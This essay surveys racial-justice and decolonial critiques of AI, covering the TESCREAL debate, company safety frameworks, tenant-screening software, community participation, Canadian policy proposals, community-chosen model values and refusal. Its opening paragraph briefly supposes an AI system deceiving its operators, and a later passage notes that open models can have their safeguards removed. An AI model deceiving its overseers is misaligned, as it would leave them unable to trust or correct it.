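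The origins of an inherited assumption can still be a reason to check it. Some arguments about AGI treat intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could have much more of than any human. Eugenicists assumed a similar scale for people, with little justification. But a safety researcher can reject that scale and still worry about AI, because a system that is good at writing software and deceiving its operators could be dangerous even if no single number described its intelligence.

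Critics of Gebru and Torres also object that the acronym TESCREAL groups together people who disagree. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, contrasts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cost lives. Brennan grants that the two share some premises, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future, but Republicans and Democrats also share premises, such as a belief in elections.

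Torres replies that the two camps' "respective visions of the future are more or less identical", a remark that DAIR quotes. Their visions may be that similar, but the two camps would give opposite advice to a company deciding whether to build AGI next year. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which itself criticises how people talk about AGI, also warns sceptics against treating their opponents as all alike.

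Gebru and Torres mainly criticise people who are trying to build AGI, and Silva and Oduro extend the criticism to people who study its dangers. The two groups overlap, but criticism of the second needs its own evidence. Gebru and Torres make a safety argument themselves. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they object to systems with "undefined" applications. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but a system meant for everything has no such specification.

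Some longtermists accept part of the criticism. *noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics, but concedes that the movement has a racial imbalance. Whatever Huxley believed, that imbalance could affect which harms its members notice.

### Would a catastrophe spare anyone?

Human extinction would kill everyone, including all Black people, and smaller disasters usually hurt poor people most. Research that prevented an engineered pandemic would therefore protect Black people even if the papers' abstracts didn't mention them.

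Some safety advocates have drawn a harsher conclusion from this, that threats to humanity's survival matter more than AI's other harms. When an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once humans are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro quote both men as evidence that the field does not count harm to Black people as catastrophic.

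Tegmark's remark is true only if extinction happens. If the chance of extinction were 10 per cent, the other issues would still matter in nine cases out of ten. How to divide money and researchers depends on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, and how far extra work would reduce it. Brennan argues that the dispute is really about such facts, because someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than someone who doesn't.

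Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the opposing view that attention to remote risks takes resources from people AI is harming now. The conference counts give this view mixed support. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, from 318 to 1,213, so safety research did not stop the field from growing. But at the machine learning and language conferences, ethics had fallen to 4.2 per cent of papers by 2025, while safety had reached 6.4 per cent. Showing that safety research displaced ethics research would require evidence on funding and jobs.

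### Discrimination in company safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, beyond which they would add safeguards to a model or hold it back. For example, if tests showed that a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company would have to secure and restrict the model before release.

According to Silva and Oduro, the frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold for discrimination. A company could find that its model systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or hiring, and its framework would not require it to act.

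Companies may still act against this harm under discrimination law or other internal rules. Thresholds also suit abilities that models do not yet have, whereas discrimination by AI already happens. But a company could set a limit on an existing harm, such as the largest gap it will accept in how its model treats job applicants who write in different dialects.

The word "safety" can cover discrimination. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 has a section on bias among the risks from malfunctions, so Roytburg and Miller's claim that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias is too strong.

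Silva and Oduro name two companies whose frameworks do cover discrimination. Cohere includes discriminatory outcomes under harm from ordinary, non-malicious use. NVIDIA lists "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. The rule's effect will depend on how many people a model must discriminate against before NVIDIA considers the discrimination "at scale".

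## What would the critics have developers and governments do?

The critics' mildest proposals are questions for developers to ask before building a system. More ambitious proposals would give the people AI affects some control over data, models and policy, and the most drastic would stop some systems altogether. The critics are usually clear about who has too much power now, but few have tested whether their remedies reduce harm.

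### Questions for a tenant-screening tool

Dancy and Saucier want developers to keep asking five sets of questions throughout a project. Screening software for landlords, which predicts whether an applicant will be a reliable tenant, illustrates what developers might learn by asking them.

| Question | What the developers might find |
|---|---|
| Whom will the system affect, over what period, and how have anti-Black policies treated them before? | Applicants from families whom landlords and lenders long kept out of certain neighbourhoods. A rejection can decide where a child goes to school for years. |
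| Why build it, and why organise the data this way? | Landlords want the rent on time. Credit scores are easy to buy, but they mostly record other debts. |
| Where might it connect to structural racism, past or present? | Eviction records, which may list a tenant whom a landlord took to court and lost to. |
| What are its building blocks, and how might they be implicitly anti-Black? | Credit, eviction and criminal records, each of which can carry over earlier unequal treatment. |
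| Does it need anti-Blackness to be "equitable", or to function at all? | The team could remove those records and see whether the software still predicts unpaid rent. |

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied to rent a flat using a housing voucher, through which a public agency pays much of the rent. The management company rejected her because SafeRent, a screening firm, had given her a low score, although her landlord of 17 years had given her a good reference. She and others sued, arguing that the score relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside body validated the score.

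Developers who had asked why they were using credit scores would probably have noticed that a voucher already covers much of the rent. But it took a lawsuit to change the product, and Dancy and Saucier offer no evidence that developers who ask their questions build fairer tools. A company could test this by giving the questions to half of its teams and having outside auditors compare the results. The customers would still be landlords rather than rejected applicants, so a team could answer every question honestly and sell the tool anyway.

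Workman and Dancy want developers to ask whether a tool should exist. They want to encourage, or if necessary require, the people who can bring a technology into existence to learn what it will do to others, and they leave detailed solutions to later work. They would also reserve the word "creation" for things that cause no additional destruction. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly everything, including medicines with side effects. A more practical test is to compare the tool with the alternatives. Instead of scoring applicants, a landlord could telephone the previous landlord, check the voucher and accept the first applicant who meets published conditions. If that works as well, the score is unnecessary. But if the landlord would otherwise judge applicants by their names and accents, a well-designed score might be fairer.

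### Learning from the people affected

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics, which they say are not a conclusive method. One is a "critical technical practice", an idea from the AI researcher Philip Agre, who wanted engineers to question their own assumptions as part of the technical work. An ethics review at the end of a project comes too late for this. Critical engineers can also use AI to expose injustice. In one study Mohamed and colleagues cite, researchers used machine learning to look for differences by race, gender and type of insurance in deaths and psychiatric readmissions.

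"Reverse tutelage" means that people at the centre of power learn from people at its edges. Mohamed and colleagues point out that colonial powers often learned from their colonies, and they want AI developers to do the same deliberately, through dialogue, better documentation and joint design. Their best example is software that scores the toxicity of comments. People affected by the software exposed its limitations, and its developers documented improvements in later versions.

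The example shows that outsiders can find faults that developers miss. But here they found the faults after the software was in use, and its owner decided what to fix. Mollema warns that companies can use participation as cover, and that reverse tutelage can repeat an old story in which a generous North allows the South to join. Mollema would keep the idea but apply it to any affected group, wherever it lives.

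The remaining tactic is to build political communities strong enough to own, contest and reverse technology. Mohamed and colleagues name existing groups such as Black in AI, Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation. They ask developers to replace benevolence with solidarity. Solidarity is hard to measure, but it is much easier to check whether a community can get a system reversed.

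Organisers also often expect participants to give their time for free. Volunteers with no funding produced CanAfro Research Institute's *Being Black in AI* (2026), a study of how African, Caribbean and Black communities fare in Canada's AI industry and policy. They wrote it partly for policymakers, who got the research without paying for it. Paying contributors would solve that problem, but organisers could still ignore their advice.

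Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) try to address this second problem in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*, an essay published through the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech programme. They argue that the last people to be believed about a harm are usually those closest to it, who noticed it first, and that a single official who can override a computer is a poor safeguard. They want companies to set thresholds in advance, based on community reports as well as statistics, and to pause or redirect a system when it crosses one.

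Styles founded Measure, an organisation that tried part of this with the city of Austin, Texas. About 409 residents attended five meetings in 2025 and 2026, and Measure published briefs based on what they said, which informed recommendations for the city's AI policy. This shows that residents will take part and that a city will listen, but the essay does not describe any system that the residents paused.

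Measure is now testing the method with 13 community organisations. A team discusses a local problem, an AI system drafts a description of it, and the team checks the draft for stereotypes, invented facts and missing perspectives before anyone uses it. Even a good result would show only that groups can correct a document, which is much easier than stopping a benefits agency from using faulty software. To learn whether working as a group matters, Measure could give the same drafts to single reviewers and compare how many errors they and the groups find.

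### A council with a right to an answer

Canadian critics have made the most detailed proposals to a government. In July 2025, 70 experts met in Toronto to discuss AI and racial justice. The convener, the law professor Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, made five recommendations in the conference report, *Black Futures by Design* (2026). The first would change Canada's rules for automated decisions by federal departments. Before using a system in one of the two highest-impact categories, a department would need independent reviewers to check its results by race and immigration status. The department would have to publish the findings, and a large enough racial gap would automatically suspend the system.

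Effoduh also wants a permanent Black advisory council that could review draft laws and commission research. The minister would still make the decision, but would have to answer the council's public recommendations in writing. This is a sensible protection against token consultation, because journalists and voters could challenge a written refusal.

The other recommendations are a fund for Black-led AI companies and research, bans on several uses of AI, and support for Afrofuturism, a tradition in art and thought that imagines technology through Black history and culture. The fund responds to the difficulty of getting small loans. Many Black-owned businesses need only a few thousand dollars, but participants said banks tune their lending software to larger loans.

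The participants disagreed about whether health systems should record patients' race. Some thought that nobody can see unequal treatment without such records, and others feared that officials would misuse them or stigmatise people. Effoduh's audits require these records, so Effoduh in effect agrees with the first group. Participants also worried that the cost of complying with new rules would drive out small Black businesses and leave the market to large companies. They suggested funding and lighter rules for small firms, though lighter rules could leave those firms' customers less protected.

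### Whose morals should a chatbot have?

Companies that build language models train them to behave well, which many researchers call alignment. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023), a researcher at IBM, objects that companies choose the morals, treat them as universal and sell access to a model that nobody else can properly change. Varshney compares the companies with colonial capitals, whose rulers also replaced local morals with their own.

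Varshney sets four requirements. Developers should be able to adapt a model to the people who will use it, and those people should supply its values. They should be able to express those values as stories, music or dance as well as commandments, and they should be able to afford the whole process.

The proposal draws on a distinction in Hindu thought between duties that everyone shares and duties that depend on the situation. Everyone has a duty to be truthful, for example, but a doctor may lie to protect a patient from shock. Varshney would have communities write their own values, turn them into small add-ons to an open model, and store the add-ons in a public library. A controller program would pick those that suit each conversation and learn from the results.

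A method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces how many numbers a developer has to train to make an add-on. Suppose one layer of a model has a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or 16,777,216 numbers. Full retraining adjusts all of them. With LoRA, the developer keeps the table fixed and trains two thin tables, perhaps 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Together the thin tables hold 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the original.

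Varshney's paper proposes a design for this system but doesn't test it. The closest working example it gives is UlizaLlama. Jacaranda Health, which works on maternal health in East Africa, built it by training Meta's open model Llama 2 on another 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili, then teaching it to answer questions on health care and farming. This shows that a small organisation can adapt a large model, but not that mothers got better advice or that the adapted model has different morals.

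Openness is risky because anyone who can add values to a model can also remove its safeguards. Varshney cites researchers who judged the extra danger from open models negligible, and calls such worries paternalistic. But those researchers were judging the models of 2023, and a more capable model without safeguards could help someone do much more harm. It is also not paternalistic to protect people outside the community, who never agreed to its choice of values.

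### Languages that their speakers control

Some communities have built language technology themselves. Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers, has worked on African languages since 2019. In a 2020 paper, its members reported translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and people checked the quality of the translations for about a third of them. Contributors without formal training were credited as authors. The Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI got no such credit and had no say in what the labels were for.

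Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has gone further in keeping control of its data. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded roughly 300 hours. Te Hiku used the recordings to train software that transcribes Māori, and by 2024 it reported 92 per cent accuracy. It has refused to sell the recordings to outside companies, and its licence allows only uses that benefit Māori.

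These projects are the best evidence that the critics' ideas can produce working technology, and they also show the limits of local control. A licence protects the recordings that a community holds, but it can't stop a company from collecting others. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition system it released in 2022, partly on more than a thousand hours of Māori speech from the internet, and members of Te Hiku protested. Preventing such collection would take a law, probably one that applied outside New Zealand.

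Mollema would doubt that such projects can succeed by themselves. Mollema calls decolonising AI "disenclosure", a term from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe that means removing the barriers colonialism put up between people. Political disenclosure would end the barriers that AI systems enforce, such as racial profiling at borders, and the monopolies that profit from them. Ecological disenclosure would repair the places that supply AI's minerals and energy. Epistemic disenclosure would give authority to the knowledge of people AI now harms.

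Mollema argues that any local attempt not aligned with a worldwide movement against colonial power will fail. Te Hiku's transcription software works without such a movement, so the claim is too strong, although the Whisper episode gives it some support. Mollema leaves the practical steps to future work and says that concepts which don't help people intervene in the world should be discarded. It is not yet clear that disenclosure meets that standard, because Mollema uses it to identify barriers without saying who should remove which one first.

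### When local values have their own ranking

A community that chooses its chatbot's values may build in its own inequalities. Varshney says that a person's particular duties depend on "station, reputation, skill, family, relationships", among other things. Caste also ranks people by station and family. If the senior men of a village wrote its add-on, the chatbot might tell a young Dalit woman (from the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy) to accept her place.

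Universal rules have helped people in her position. B. R. Ambedkar, himself a Dalit, led the drafting of India's constitution, which abolished untouchability for everyone, regardless of what their village thought. Varshney counts the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic used to guide its model Claude, as an example of moral universalism that can be accused of coloniality. But the young woman might well prefer Claude's advice to her elders'.

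Varshney anticipates the objection and gives several answers. Some historians think that British rule made caste more rigid. Hindu tradition includes critics, such as Ambedkar, who argued fiercely with its scriptures, and some reformers believe that people can separate caste from the rest of the tradition. Varshney also keeps common duties, such as not harming others, alongside the particular ones. These answers show that a Hindu approach need not support caste, but they leave open who speaks for a community and what happens to a member who disagrees. An add-on would be safer if each user could turn it off, but that would make the individual the final judge, which is close to the Western view that Varshney wants to get away from.

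Hindu nationalists have adopted the language of decolonisation. Fouzdar (2025), in *Anti-colonial Thought and the Global Right*, lists Indian policies that supporters justify as decolonisation, including a naval badge based on the seal of the Hindu king Shivaji and a greater emphasis on Hindi in the new penal codes. The magazine of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, the parent organisation of the ruling party, described British and Islamic rule as colonial projects with the same aims. On that view, decolonising India means undoing Muslim influence as well as British.

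In *Debunking Hindutva Appropriation of Decolonial Thought*, Menon (2022) argues that this scholarship calls for a return to Hindu "indigeneity" and hides the exclusion of marginalised groups. Menon's main example is the lawyer J. Sai Deepak, whose book draws on the idea of coloniality. According to ThePrint, Deepak rejects the idea of "Hindu nationalism". In the United States, some Hindu groups use anti-racist and decolonial language while trying to suppress discussion of caste violence, according to The Immanent Frame (2022).

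The dispute is over whether the theory invites this use, and the writer Meera Nanda thinks it does. In Logos' *India's Conservative Revolution*, she says that postcolonial and decolonial theory give the Hindu right "fresh ammunition and scholarly respectability". Kafila's *The hopeless quest for a pure incorruptible knowledge* (2025) defends decolonial scholars against the suggestion that they had secretly been right-wing, and compares their case with what has happened to other bodies of knowledge. This defence is fair up to a point, since eugenicists used Darwin's theory without discrediting it.

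Nanda's charge is still a useful warning about design, because a theory that locates domination mainly in the West explains less about domination by a local majority. If a government ordered an AI company to replace "colonial" values with national ones, Varshney's first two requirements would not give the company grounds to refuse. The company would also need to know whether Muslims, Dalits and women had helped choose the values, and whether they could reject them.

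### Refusal

People refuse AI by banning a use of it, by working to abolish the institution it serves, or by declining to take part. Dutch campaigners managed a ban in court. The government had used a system called SyRI to combine personal data and flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil society groups sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it because the law behind it violated the right to private life. (Mollema blames SyRI for a scandal in which Dutch families fell into debt and lost custody of children after false accusations of fraud. That scandal arose from the tax authority's checks on childcare benefits, which used different software.)

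Effoduh would have Canada ban live facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing based on biased crime records, risk scores in immigration and child welfare, and biometric monitoring of farm workers and temporary foreign workers. Effoduh would also let people harmed by a banned system sue without proving exactly how the algorithm caused the harm. Conference participants described the cases of Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, two Somali women whose refugee status Canadian officials moved to revoke after false face matches with people who had entered as Kenyans. These cases are a good argument for a ban on deciding refugee status by face match, but a ban on risk scores in child welfare would need separate evidence.

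Child welfare also shows that a system rejected in one place can be adopted in another. Mohamed and colleagues criticise New Zealand's plans to predict which children were at risk, because the work first targeted Māori, who had long faced racism from public institutions. In 2015 the responsible minister, Anne Tolley, blocked a trial that would have scored newborn babies and then tracked them, without intervening, to see whether the predictions came true. The next year Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using a related tool from some of the same researchers. Tolley's decision prevented an indefensible experiment but left open whether a better-designed tool would protect children more fairly than social workers do without one.

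Abolitionists would answer that this is the wrong comparison. In their view, if an agency takes Black or Indigenous children from their parents too readily, helping it choose families more accurately will keep it going, and the money would do more good as direct support for poor families. This is a serious argument where support can replace the agency's work, but it is less convincing when a child is in immediate danger. Not all abolitionists reject technology. Ruha Benjamin wants people to develop "abolitionist tools" and audits of their own.

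People who are offered only a token role may decide not to take part. Gideon Christian, a law professor who studies racial bias in AI, described doing this in Policy Options (2025). In September 2025 Canada's AI minister named a task force of 27 people, none of them Black, to advise on national strategy. After Christian and others sent an open letter with 60 signatures, the government added one Black member, a university student without substantial expertise in AI. Christian did not object to the student but thought the appointment was symbolic. He sent nothing to the task force's consultation because he did not want to lend it moral legitimacy.

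Refusing to advise a government puts little pressure on it if it didn't want the advice. The task force could finish its work without Christian's ten years of research, and Black Canadians might have been better off if it had read that research. Christian answers that submitting evidence had already failed. During the debate on an earlier AI bill, Christian wrote to the parliamentary committee about racial bias, but the letter had no effect. Christian also offered to contribute once Black people had a meaningful part in the work.

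A general refusal of AI would be harder to defend on behalf of people who want to use it. Effoduh's participants asked for computing power and investment as well as bans, and Jacaranda Health built on an American company's model because it was useful for mothers in East Africa. Most of the critics can accept this because they refuse only particular uses or owners of AI. Te Hiku, for example, refused to sell its recordings and used them to build its own software.
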